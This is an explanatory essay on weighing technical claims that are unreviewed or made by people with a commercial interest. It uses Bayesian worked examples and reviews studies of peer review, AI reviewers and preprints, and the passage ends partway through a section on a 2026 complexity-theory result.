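# Judging technical claims that have not been peer reviewed, and claims made by people who profit from them

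## What does it mean to weigh a claim that nobody has reviewed?

An unreviewed technical claim is a statement about how something works, or how well it works, published in a document that no independent specialist has assessed for a journal or conference. Much of what people read about software, medicine and artificial intelligence consists of such claims. Researchers post papers online months before a journal decides on them, and companies publish their own test results on the day they launch a product. Readers tend to object either that nobody has peer reviewed the claim or that the people making it sell the product. Both objections have some force, and a little probability theory makes it easier to work out how much they should count and against what.

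Peer review is the assessment of a manuscript by independent specialists before a journal or conference accepts it. An unreviewed source is any document that has not been through this process. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, a set of rules from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), says that reviewers usually come from outside the journal's staff and that the editor may overrule them. It also acknowledges that the value of peer review is widely debated.

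### Who checks an unreviewed source

A preprint is a research paper that its authors post publicly before, or without, peer review. Most preprints are on servers that do some light checking. On arXiv, which physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists use, volunteer experts do the checking. *Volunteer Moderators*, the server's own description, calls their work "quick checks". A moderator checks whether a paper is filed under the right subject and would interest professional researchers. If the paper seems acceptable, the moderator does nothing and it goes up.

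Biology's main server, bioRxiv, has a slightly longer procedure (bioRxiv, 2022). Staff check that the submission is complete and contains new data, and software searches it for plagiarism. A volunteer scientist then considers whether the manuscript is biological research and whether posting it could harm the public. Screening usually takes 24 to 48 hours, and about 5% of submissions fail. The sister server for clinical research, medRxiv, added an outside clinical scientist to the screening, but MDedge reported at medRxiv's launch that nobody would examine study design or the strength of the science. Readers can therefore infer that a paper on one of these servers looks like research and probably won't harm the public, but they can infer very little about whether its result is right.

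Since late 2025, arXiv has required computer science review articles and position papers to pass peer review before they are posted, because, as The Decoder reported, AI "paper factories" were producing them in bulk. In 2026 it added a one-year ban for authors who leave plain signs of unchecked AI output, such as invented references. According to Economist Writing Every Day, a banned author must afterwards have each paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before arXiv will host it. These rules catch carelessness and bulk production, but arXiv still posts ordinary research papers without a specialist having worked through their arguments.

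Companies publish technical reports and white papers. A technical report describes how a developer built a system and how the system did on tests. A white paper is usually shorter and written for buyers, and it describes a problem and argues for the company's solution. The distinction is loose, and some documents that companies call technical reports are effectively white papers. Anyone can write blog and forum posts, including the same companies and their critics.

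| Source | Who checks it before it appears | Who may check it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | The authors; the server's screeners, for scope, form and possible harm | Any specialist; a journal's reviewers, if the authors submit it |
| Company technical report | The company's own staff; sometimes outside testers whom the company invites | Rival firms, academics and customers, where they can get at the system |
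| White paper | The company's product and marketing staff | Customers who run their own trial; journalists |
| Blog or forum post | The writer, and perhaps a friend who reads the draft | Commenters, sometimes within hours |

Nobody is obliged to do the checks in the right-hand column. A striking preprint in a crowded field may get more scrutiny in a week than a journal's two or three reviewers could give it, while a dull white paper may get none. A reader has to look to find out how much scrutiny a claim has had.

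### Commercial interest and conflict of interest

The complaint that "they sell it" concerns a commercial interest, meaning that the person making a claim stands to gain money if others believe it. Conflict of interest is a broader idea, which the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines as a set of circumstances in which a secondary interest might unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary one. A researcher's primary interest is getting the result right. The secondary interest may be money, promotion, recognition or a favour to a friend. The conflict exists whether or not anyone gives in to it, so pointing one out is not an accusation. The committee explains that rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count and regulate, not because it necessarily corrupts people more.

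The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) takes a similar position in *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*. It adds personal rivalries and intellectual beliefs to the list and leaves readers to judge whether a disclosed relationship matters to the paper. An academic who has argued for ten years that automated code review is useless has a conflict of interest but no commercial interest, whereas an engineer who tests such a tool for its vendor has both.

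### One claim, worked through

Suppose a company sells an automated code-review service, which reads each change a programmer proposes and flags likely mistakes before the change goes into the product. The company states in a white paper that it ran a trial and that the service reduces defects. No outside specialist has assessed the white paper, and the company earns money when readers believe it.

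Bayes' rule gives the way to update a belief on new evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a reader gives the claim before seeing the new evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The odds are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a prior of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

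For a positive trial result, that ratio is the test's statistical power divided by its false-positive rate. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The false-positive rate is the probability that it reports an effect when there is none. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power and accept a 5% false-positive rate, so a positive result is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 times as probable if the service works as if it does nothing. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015) adopt this ratio as their standard for ordinary circumstances in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*. Multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by 16 gives 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

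Counting cases gives the same answer. If 1,000 services like this one each get a single proper trial, and 200 of them work, the trials detect 160 of those 200 and wrongly pass 40 of the 800 that do not work. So 160 of the 200 positive results are correct.

By itself, a ratio of 16 is respectable but not overwhelming evidence. The statistician Richard Royall proposed treating a ratio above 8 as fairly strong evidence and a ratio of 32 as strong evidence, benchmarks that *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009) repeats.

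The 20% prior is an assumption, but it falls within the range of success rates that technology companies have reported from testing changes to their own products. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) collects published rates, which run from 8% for Airbnb's search team, through 10% at Booking.com and Netflix and 15% at Bing, to 33% at Microsoft. Those are mostly changes to websites, and a service that a firm has chosen to bring to market may be more likely to work than a typical idea on trial. Still, most of the ideas these companies tested didn't work, so it is sensible for a reader to start with a low prior.

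The next table applies three likelihood ratios to priors from that range.

| Prior | Ratio of 16 (80% power) | Ratio of 4 (20% power) | Ratio of 2.44 (p-value of exactly 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 58% | 26% | 18% |
| 20% | 80% | 50% | 38% |
| 33% | 89% | 66% | 55% |

The last column depends on the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. Researchers usually count a result as significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The ratio of 16 is right for a reader who knows only that the result was significant, because it averages over p-values just under 0.05 and p-values far below it. If the company also discloses that the p-value was exactly 0.05, Bayarri and colleagues show that under quite general conditions the result supports the claim by at most 2.44 to 1. A reader who gave the claim a 20% chance beforehand should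 then give it no more than 38%. A p-value of 0.001 can support the claim by as much as 53 to 1.

A smaller adjustment favours the company. The usual 5% false positive rate is split evenly between false improvements and false harms. Kohavi and colleagues count only improvements as successes, so they use 2.5%. This doubles the ratio to 32 and raises the probability from a 20% prior to 89%. The calculation with 16 is more cautious.

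Low power does far more damage, as a real case from Kohavi and colleagues shows. A website that collects marketing experiments publicised a test of two landing pages under a headline about a 337% rise in conversions, meaning visitors who took the action the page was designed to prompt. The original page had 3 conversions from 82 visitors, and the new one had 12 from 75. The p-value of 0.009 looks convincing, but a test of that size had only about a 3% chance of detecting a 10% improvement, already a large effect for a single change. Detecting one reliably would have taken about 41,600 visitors per page. Even with Microsoft's success rate as the prior, Kohavi and colleagues put the chance that the finding was false at 63%. After they and others complained, the website added a note that the test was underpowered and suggested running it again, an example of what the right-hand column of the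 earlier table describes.

One reader of their paper objected that if the true improvement was 337%, then 36 visitors per page would have been enough. The arithmetic is fair, but Kohavi replied that researchers must fix the power before the experiment, and that in his experience improvements above 5% are rare. They disagree about which "true" effect to compare with "no effect", and nobody should use the data to choose it. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), a blog post from Error Statistics, makes a related but more general criticism of Royall's approach. It argues that the likelihood ratio always favors the hypothesis that fits the data best, however implausible, and that defenders of the approach can only respond by giving that hypothesis a low prior. Deciding in advance how large an effect is plausible removes much of the difficulty in practice. A reader of the code-review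 company's claim should therefore ask what reduction in defects the trial was big enough to find.

### Truth, support and action

People disputing unreviewed claims usually mix up three questions: whether the claim is true, how strongly the document supports it, and whether that support is strong enough to act on. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) paraphrases Royall as making nearly the same distinction, between what the data show, what to believe, and what to do.

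*Statistics, Likelihood and Evidence*, a chapter from a Johns Hopkins statistics course, uses a medical example to separate evidence from belief and action. When a patient tests positive for a disease, the physician might conclude that the patient probably does not have it, that the patient should have treatment anyway, or that the result is evidence of the disease. All three conclusions can be right at once. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, and the test detects 95% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, a positive result is good evidence of the disease, with a likelihood ratio of 19, but the patient's probability of having it is only about 2%. Treatment may still be wise if it is cheap and safe and the disease is fatal.

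The two common objections to the white paper, that nobody reviewed it and that the company profits from its claim, are both about how strongly it supports the claim. The calculation that ended at 80% assumed the reader knew that the company had run one trial, had run it properly, and would have reported any result. An actual reader knows only that the white paper exists. The relevant ratio is therefore the probability that the company would publish such a paper if the service works, divided by the probability that it would publish one if the service does nothing. Peer review might have caught a botched trial, and a seller can leave out unfavourable trials, so both objections raise the second probability. If the reader puts it at 20% instead of 5%, the ratio drops from 16 to 4 and the belief ends at 50%. If the company would have published the same paper whether or not the service worked,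 the ratio is 1 and the belief stays at 20%.

That 20% is the probability the reader started with. A worthless white paper doesn't change the probability that the claim about the service is true, and the fact that the company sells the service doesn't by itself make it useless. The probability should fall below the prior only if a firm with a useless service is more likely to publish such a paper than a firm with a good one. *Key Concepts for Informed Choices*, a guide to judging claims about the effects of treatments, similarly says that claims without a fair comparison behind them "are not necessarily wrong", but that there is too little basis for believing them. A sceptic who sets a low prior because sellers' claims seldom hold up, and then shrinks the likelihood ratio because the company is a seller, counts the same reason for doubt twice.

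Oxman, Chalmers and Dahlgren write in *Evidence should be relevant* (2022) that what to do depends on the problem, the relevance of the evidence to it, and the balance of benefits, harms and costs. Suppose a software team would gain $60,000 from a service if it works and lose $20,000 in fees and wasted time if it doesn't. Buying pays on average whenever the probability that the service works is above 25%, since 20,000 / (60,000 + 20,000) = 0.25. So the team should buy at 80% or at 50%, even if the 50% rests on a white paper it has good reason to discount, but not at 20%.

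Suppose a maker of medical devices wants to drop its human code reviewers and rely on the service alone. It would save $100,000 if the claim is true and face a $5 million recall if it is false, so it needs to be about 98% sure of the claim. One properly run trial makes it only 80% sure, and a journal's approval of the white paper would not change that. If the trials are independent, a second one as good as the first would multiply the odds by another 16, to 64 to 1, which is a little over 98%. But if the same company ran both in the same way, they probably share any flaw in the method, and the second would multiply the odds by much less than 16.

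## How much does peer review tell a reader?

If a journal had accepted the code-review company's white paper, a reader could treat the acceptance as evidence. Its likelihood ratio would be how many times more often papers with true claims pass peer review than papers with false ones. Nobody has measured that ratio, because nobody has a list of which published claims are true. Researchers have instead planted errors in papers to see whether reviewers find them, sent the same papers to two separate sets of reviewers, and compared preprints with the versions that journals later published. Their results suggest a ratio of about 2 for an ordinary academic paper, which is useful but much lower than the 16 for a single properly run trial.

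### What reviewers find and what they miss

The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, tested 607 of its own reviewers in a study by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of two forms of training. They took three published reports of randomised trials (experiments that assign patients to treatments by chance), removed anything that identified the authors, and inserted nine major errors and five minor ones into each. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on the failings of established journals, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. On average, they found between 2.58 and 3.05 of the nine major errors and about one of the five minor ones.

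Training reviewers made little difference. Houghton describes the improvement as not significant, and Cochrane, which compiles reviews of medical evidence, concluded from ten studies that training may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors.

The *BMJ* figures probably understate reviewers' ability to find errors. Some reviewers recommended rejection before they had listed every error, and one fatal flaw is reason enough to reject a paper. In *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, Del Mar and Hoffmann (2015) advise reviewers who find a fatal flaw to report it and not review the rest. Houghton adds that some reviewers may not have known the methods of randomised trials well, and that all of them worked in the UK. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of AI in research, reports a similar result from a similar trial, in which 203 reviewers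 found about a third of ten major errors. Most readers would assume that a reviewer had at least checked whether a paper's results support its conclusions, but 68% of these reviewers did not notice that the results failed to do so.

Part of the explanation is that reviewers often don't check details, and some review forms let them say so. The 2021 review form for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked reviewers to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Only reviewers who chose 5 stated that they had checked the mathematics carefully, and those who chose 1, 2 or 3 stated that they had not.

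Published machine learning papers often contain mistakes that peer review missed. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on OpenAI's GPT-5 model and ran it on 2,500 papers from the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. The checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. It flagged an average of 4.66 per paper, and at least one in 99% of papers. The team checked 316 of these findings by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held across the whole sample, the true average would be about 6.5 mistakes per paper (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60).

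Most of these mistakes are minor. The checker marked a mistake as potentially substantive if it could change a result or mislead a typical reader, and it found at least one of those in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers. In one case, a paper listed a dataset as having 30 million pairs of examples when it had about 0.3 million. The team agreed that 62 of the 76 confirmed mistakes the checker had marked this way were substantive, and added 24 that it had not marked.

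Bianchi and colleagues counted only the mistakes that reviewers had let through. They had no comparison group of unreviewed papers, so they could not tell how many mistakes reviewers had caught and authors had fixed. The *BMJ* trial is better evidence on that point, and it suggests that a single reviewer catches roughly three serious errors in ten.

### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems now find a larger share of planted errors than those reviewers did. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of general AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The first set of errors was too easy, so Litvak made a harder one, partly by deleting information from the papers. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, caught 71 of the 100 errors for about 30 cents a paper. The worst,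 a commercial tool, caught 30. The systems tended to miss different errors, so together they caught 93.

All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. For example, Litvak had removed one paper's disclosures about preregistration (recording a plan publicly before collecting data) and its statement that it reported all measures. A careful reviewer would ask whether there were other measures, but none of the systems did.

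The difference between 71% and the 29% from the *BMJ* trial doesn't measure AI's advantage, because the papers and the errors were different and the *BMJ* reviewers could reasonably stop early. The best system in Litvak's test also wrote 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of them were false alarms. Even so, an AI system probably finds more of the mistakes visible on the page than one busy specialist does, and newer models have come out since Litvak's runs in the first half of 2026.

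Human reviewers raise false alarms too. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, split the reviews of several hundred NeurIPS papers into separate criticisms and had a language model compare the checkable ones with the papers. The papers clearly refuted 18.2% of them. That figure may be a little high, because the team used the final version of each paper, and authors may have added the missing material after the review. The team estimated that one reviewer raises only about 6% of the issues that an unlimited supply of reviewers would raise. They propose giving every reviewer an AI-completed checklist of common criticisms, which roughly halved the error in how people ranked papers in a study with 20 participants.

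AI and human reviewers seem to miss different problems. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a test where AI agents reviewed 72 student research projects. The agents reliably caught problems with code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context. In another comparison, an AI agent and a human auditor agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and a third check of the disagreements found errors by both.

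Conferences and companies have adopted AI reviewing faster than anyone has tested it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compares twelve AI reviewers on 30 real preprints in astrophysics and machine learning. The researchers relied mainly on another language model to judge the reviews and checked their procedure against a human annotator on one paper.

### Sending the same paper to two committees

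If peer review reliably measured a paper's quality, a second set of reviewers would usually reach the same decision as the first. NeurIPS, a computer science conference, has tested this twice. Computer scientists publish much of their research through conferences rather than journals. At NeurIPS, three or more reviewers usually score each paper, and then a more senior researcher, called an area chair, recommends a decision.

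In 2014 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Their 2021 paper, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other accepted 44, but only 22 were on both lists. So a rerun would have replaced about half of the accepted papers, although the sample is so small that the share kept could plausibly have been anywhere from 38% to 64%.

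The 2021 experiment was larger and gave nearly the same result. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.

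Most of these disagreements were probably over how good or interesting a paper was rather than whether it was correct, so they matter less to a reader who wants to know whether a claim is true. When the organisers asked the area chairs about papers on which the committees had split, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. The organisers had promised to accept any paper that one committee liked unless the other found a fatal flaw, meaning an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. They rejected only four papers on that ground. In other cases, one committee spotted an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed.

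*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) examines whether review is getting noisier as submissions grow. ICLR has never run a two-committee experiment, so the paper's figures come from simulation. It fits a statistical model to five years of public first-round ratings, simulates a conference that accepts the top 32% of papers by average score, and repeats the simulation with fresh reviewers. With the 2023 ratings, the second run accepts 56% of the papers accepted in the first. With the ratings for the 2027 conference, posted in late 2026, it accepts 47%. Random selection would accept 32% of them.

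Arbuzov and colleagues do not think careless reviewers caused the early part of the decline, because the spread of scores within each paper stayed roughly constant between 2023 and 2025. Over the same period, high scores became rarer and a larger share of papers ended up close to the cutoff. Then submissions more than doubled in a year, to 40,458, and the conference switched to a coarser rating scale and about three reviews per paper instead of about four. In the model, the new scale and the smaller number of reviews account for most of the last year's drop.

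*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) gives some reason to doubt the trend. It estimates how often two ICLR committees would have disagreed from 2017 to 2025, using the scores after reviewers had talked to each other and read the authors' replies. The estimates were between 20% and 25%, with no robust trend. Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in final scores, so the two analyses conflict less than they seem to. They differ over which scores a reader should care about. Final scores decide which papers get in, but reviewers may agree at the end because they have moved towards one another. At NeurIPS in 2021, discussion barely brought two committees that reviewed the same papers separately closer together, with the correlation between their average scores rising from 0.575 to 0.586.

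More agreement would not necessarily mean better decisions. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting their references would agree perfectly and learn nothing about the papers' quality. The ICLR model has a similar limitation because it defines a paper's "quality" as whatever its reviewers have in common. If most reviewers share a mistaken view, that view counts as the truth in the model.

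### Preprints and their published versions

A reader of a preprint may mainly want to know whether peer review would have changed it. Janda, Khetpal and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints*, followed all 1,399 new preprints posted on medRxiv in September 2020 for two years and found journal versions of 1,077. They compared the two versions of 547 clinical studies. The interpretation was the same or similar in 96.2% of pairs, and the numerical results for the main outcome matched exactly in 81.1%. Most of the mismatches were small, and the direction of the effect or its statistical significance differed in only five pairs.

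The paper discloses that one member of that team co-founded medRxiv and another is an affiliate of it. Both had an interest in preprints looking good, but a separate team found much the same. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, followed 152 trials that appeared as preprints in 2021, of which 119 reached a journal. They found at least one substantial difference between the versions in 54.6% of the published trials, but their broad definition included, for example, an added secondary outcome or a new subgroup. The conclusion changed in only two trials, or 1.7%. In one, a negative result became positive after the authors changed their statistical method. In the other, the authors withdrew a positive preprint because of errors in the analysis and later published a negative result.

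Two studies from the first months of the pandemic found more change. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of preprints with those of the published articles. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* (Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues, 2020) compared results and conclusions between preprint and article, and between successive versions of a preprint.

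| Study | What the team compared | Share of preprints in a journal by the cutoff | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janda and colleagues | 547 clinical studies | 77% after two years | Interpretation in 3.8%; main numerical result in 18.9% |
| Bai and colleagues | 119 COVID-19 trials | 78% after 9 to 21 months | Something substantial in 54.6%; conclusion in 1.7% |
| Brierley and colleagues | 184 biomedical papers | 3% to 4% within a few months | A major change to a conclusion in 7.2%, or 17.2% for COVID-19 papers |
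| Oikonomidi and colleagues | 139 COVID-19 studies with several versions | 20% within months | Results in 30%; conclusion in 24% |

The share of changed conclusions ranges from 1.7% to 24%, largely because the teams defined a change differently. Bai and colleagues counted a change only if authors started or stopped claiming a benefit. Oikonomidi and colleagues also counted cases where authors added or dropped a warning that their findings were uncertain.

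Comparing preprints with their journal versions leaves out preprints that no journal published. Oikonomidi and colleagues reduced this selection problem by also comparing successive versions of those preprints, but the other three comparisons omit them. In Janda's sample, 23% of preprints had not reached a journal after two years. So out of every 100 preprints, about 77 reached a journal, and about 74 did so with their interpretation intact. The comparison doesn't show how many of the other 23 were right. If all of them were wrong, a reader who trusted a random preprint's interpretation would be misled much more often than the 96.2% suggests.

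Trials that have not reached a journal are probably worse on average, though probably not all wrong. Bai and colleagues rated each trial's risk of bias, meaning how far its design and conduct could have pushed the result away from the truth. At any given time, an unpublished trial with a low risk of bias was about three times as likely to reach a journal as one with a high risk. Small trials also reached journals more slowly than large ones. Whether the result was positive made no clear difference.

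Even for the preprints that did reach a journal, close agreement with the published version may mean that the preprint was right the first time or that the reviewers missed its errors. Given how few planted errors the *BMJ* reviewers found, a reader can't assume the preprint was right. The comparisons do show fairly well that review seldom changes a paper's conclusions. If the label "peer reviewed" carries information, most of it must come from which papers journals turn away and from what authors do before they submit.

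The main reason not to extend the finding about preprints to white papers is that authors do a good deal of work before they submit to a journal. Oikonomidi and colleagues contacted authors about 272 unpublished COVID-19 preprints and received replies about 123. Journals had accepted two of these, and the authors had submitted or planned to submit 116 more. People who expect specialists to read their work have a reason to describe their methods and drop claims they can't defend, and they do some of this before they post the preprint. A company that writes a white paper for its customers doesn't have specialist readers to prepare for.

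### What the label is worth

Reviewers do sort papers by quality, so critics go too far when they write, as they sometimes do, as though peer review did nothing. Houghton quotes Drummond Rennie, an editor at the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, as saying that regulators would never have allowed it onto the market if it were a drug. In the simulated ICLR conference for 2027, the median accepted paper ranked above 75% of the others in quality and the median rejected paper above only 38%. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the 2014 NeurIPS reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers and a weak one among rejected papers. Authors withdrew 56% of the lowest-scoring tenth of ICLR papers in 2025, against 0.5% of the top tenth.

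In the ICLR model's 2023 simulation, 67.5% of the accepted papers belonged in the top 32%. The accepted list and the top group are the same size, so a paper in the top group also had a 67.5% chance of acceptance, while any other paper had a 15% chance. Acceptance was therefore about 4.4 times as likely for a top paper, and the same calculation gives 3.0 for 2027. But these ratios measure how strongly acceptance suggests that reviewers in general would like a paper, and they may like a wrong paper because it is exciting or dislike a correct one because it is dull.

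The planted errors are a better guide to correctness. Suppose a paper has one serious error that is visible in the manuscript, and three reviewers work independently, each with a 29% chance of catching it. All three will miss it 36% of the time (0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71). If a caught error always leads to rejection, and novelty and everything else reviewers care about affect sound and flawed papers equally, then sound papers are accepted 1 / 0.36 = 2.8 times as often as flawed ones.

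Authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, so passing peer review is weaker evidence that a paper is sound. Cortes and Lawrence traced 427 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 to other venues. If a sound paper has a 50% chance of acceptance at each journal and a flawed one 18%, and authors will try up to three journals, then 87.5% of sound papers and 45% of flawed ones eventually pass peer review. Sound papers are then just under twice as likely to pass as flawed ones, compared with about 2.8 times as likely at a single journal.

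The COVID-19 trials give a similar answer. If the publication rates that Bai and colleagues measured for each level of risk held throughout the follow-up, roughly 93% of the low-risk trials and 54% of the high-risk ones had reached a journal by the end. A low-risk trial was therefore 1.7 times as likely as a high-risk one to have a journal version. Failure to reach a journal is more informative than success, because about 46% of the high-risk trials were still unpublished, against 7% of the low-risk ones, a ratio of more than 6. But it is informative only when authors are trying to publish and have had time to do it. A three-week-old preprint has not had time to pass peer review, and a company may never have sent its white paper to a journal.

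A ratio of 2 is therefore a reasonable working figure for judging whether a study's methods are sound, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3. It raises a belief of 20% to 33%, and a belief of 50% to 67%. These calculations assume that reviewers miss errors independently of one another. If some errors are hard for everybody to see, the ratio is lower.

It is also lower for the question that usually matters, whether the claim is true. A false claim may contain no visible error. In the earlier count, 40 useless services passed a trial by luck, and a reviewer who examined their reports would find nothing wrong. A reviewer also cannot see an unfavourable trial that a company ran and left out.

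In the code-review example, the reader whose belief ended at 50% had put the chance of a favourable white paper at 80% if the service was good and 20% if it was useless. Luck accounts for 5 percentage points of that 20%. The other 15 come from botched trials, which reviewers can sometimes catch, and unreported trials, which they can't. The reader doesn't know how those 15 points are split, so the next table shows three possible splits, assuming that reviewers miss 36% of the botched trials.

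| Source of the other 15 points | Chance that a useless service leads to a paper that passes review | Likelihood ratio of the reviewed paper | Belief, from a prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All botched trials | 10.4% | 7.7 | 66% |
| Half botched, half unreported | 15.2% | 5.3 | 57% |
| All unreported trials | 20% | 4 | 50% |

The label multiplies the odds by 1.9 in the first row and by 1.3 in the second. In the third it doesn't change the odds, so the reader would do as well with the white paper.

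Real reviewers do little to change that third row. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* reports that reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. A reader could in principle notice those deficiencies in the manuscript, but would see no sign of a trial that was left out. Del Mar and Hoffmann recommend that reviewers compare a trial report with its published protocol or its entry in a public registry, to check that it includes every outcome measured, but they describe this as an extra step. It also works only if someone registered the trial before it began. If the code-review company ran its trials privately, its reviewers would have nothing to compare the paper with.

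## What can a reader check in an unreviewed claim?

In studies where researchers plant errors in papers, peer reviewers miss most of the errors, and a white paper usually has no reviewers. Readers therefore have to work out which parts of a claim they can check themselves, because they don't need to trust the author about those parts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, gives an example in his essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). A famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising statement about rocks. With nothing else to go on, a listener might give the geologist's statement a 90% chance of being true and the boy's 10%. Then both give full technical arguments that are equally good, and their references check out. If the listener can follow the arguments, the geologist's statement now has at best a minor advantage.

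Fact A screens off fact B when someone who knows A learns nothing more about the question from B. Yudkowsky's illustration is a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is running. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9% (0.10 × 0.90). Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. In the same way, the truth of a claim affects what experts believe only through the arguments and evidence they have seen. So for a reader who has the whole argument,

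P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

An author's reputation matters less and less as the reader's check improves. Suppose 90% of a careful author's proofs are sound but only 50% of a careless author's are. A reader checks one proof from each, using a method that always passes a sound proof, and finds no errors in either. The table shows how likely each proof is to be sound.

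| Share of flawed proofs that slip past the reader | Careful author | Careless author |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no real check) | 90% | 50% |
| 30% | 97% | 77% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

The gap between the two authors shrinks from 40 points to 20 and then to less than one.

Most readers of technical claims are near the top of that table. Yudkowsky accepts that authority never becomes completely irrelevant, because a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out, and judging a single step may take decades of experience. Experts also seldom write down everything that persuaded them. Specialists have the same trouble with each other's work. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that he assumes a new proof is wrong until it convinces him, yet he gave up on fully understanding some of the best-known results in his own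 field. For those he trusts the authors and "others who hopefully have read the paper".

### How far a reader can get without trusting the author

Authors differ in how much they give a reader to check. The table runs from the most checkable kind of support to the least.

| What the author supplies | What a reader can check | What the reader must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| A machine-checked proof | Every step, by running the checker | That the formal statement means what the author says, unless the reader can read it |
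| Code and data | Whether the analysis gives the published result, and whether other analyses agree | That the data are genuine and complete |
| A method described well enough to repeat | Whether a new trial gives a similar result | That the author followed the method, until somebody repeats it |
| A bare number | Whether it is plausible beside other figures | How the author obtained it |
| An assertion | Whether it fits what the reader already knows | Everything else |

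Publishing a little more detail can move a claim up the table. The website that advertised a 337% rise in conversions also printed the number of visitors and conversions for each page. Kohavi and colleagues needed only those four counts to show that the test was far too small. If the website had printed only the percentage, they could have said little more than that it looked too good to be true.

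Two of OpenAI's claims about problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős fall at opposite ends of the table. In October 2025, according to Live in the Future (2026), one of the company's vice presidents posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of the problems, showed within days that the model had found solutions already in the literature, and the executive deleted the post. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about unit distances, an Erdős problem on how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart, and Bloom signed the companion paper. OpenAI had the same commercial interest both times, but in May it supplied a proof that specialists could read.

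The code-review company cannot supply a proof that its service reduces defects, because that depends on how programmers behave. The most it can do is release its trial data and analysis code. A reader could then recompute the result and see whether the company had dropped any teams from the comparison, but could not see whether it had run other trials. A customer can avoid this problem by running a separate trial. If the customer thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true after reading the white paper, a positive result from a trial with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate raises that probability to 94%, provided that the customer doesn't copy the company's method.

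### A theorem from two companies with something to sell

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the puzzle of deciding whether a set of on-off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. Testing every combination of n switches takes 2^n attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the time needed by any method must also grow exponentially with n. Formally, there is some constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume this hypothesis or a stronger one.

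On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the hypothesis. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes time of about 2^O(n log log n / √log n), multiplied by a factor that grows much more slowly. As n grows, the exponent becomes a smaller fraction of n, so it eventually falls below cn for any positive constant c.

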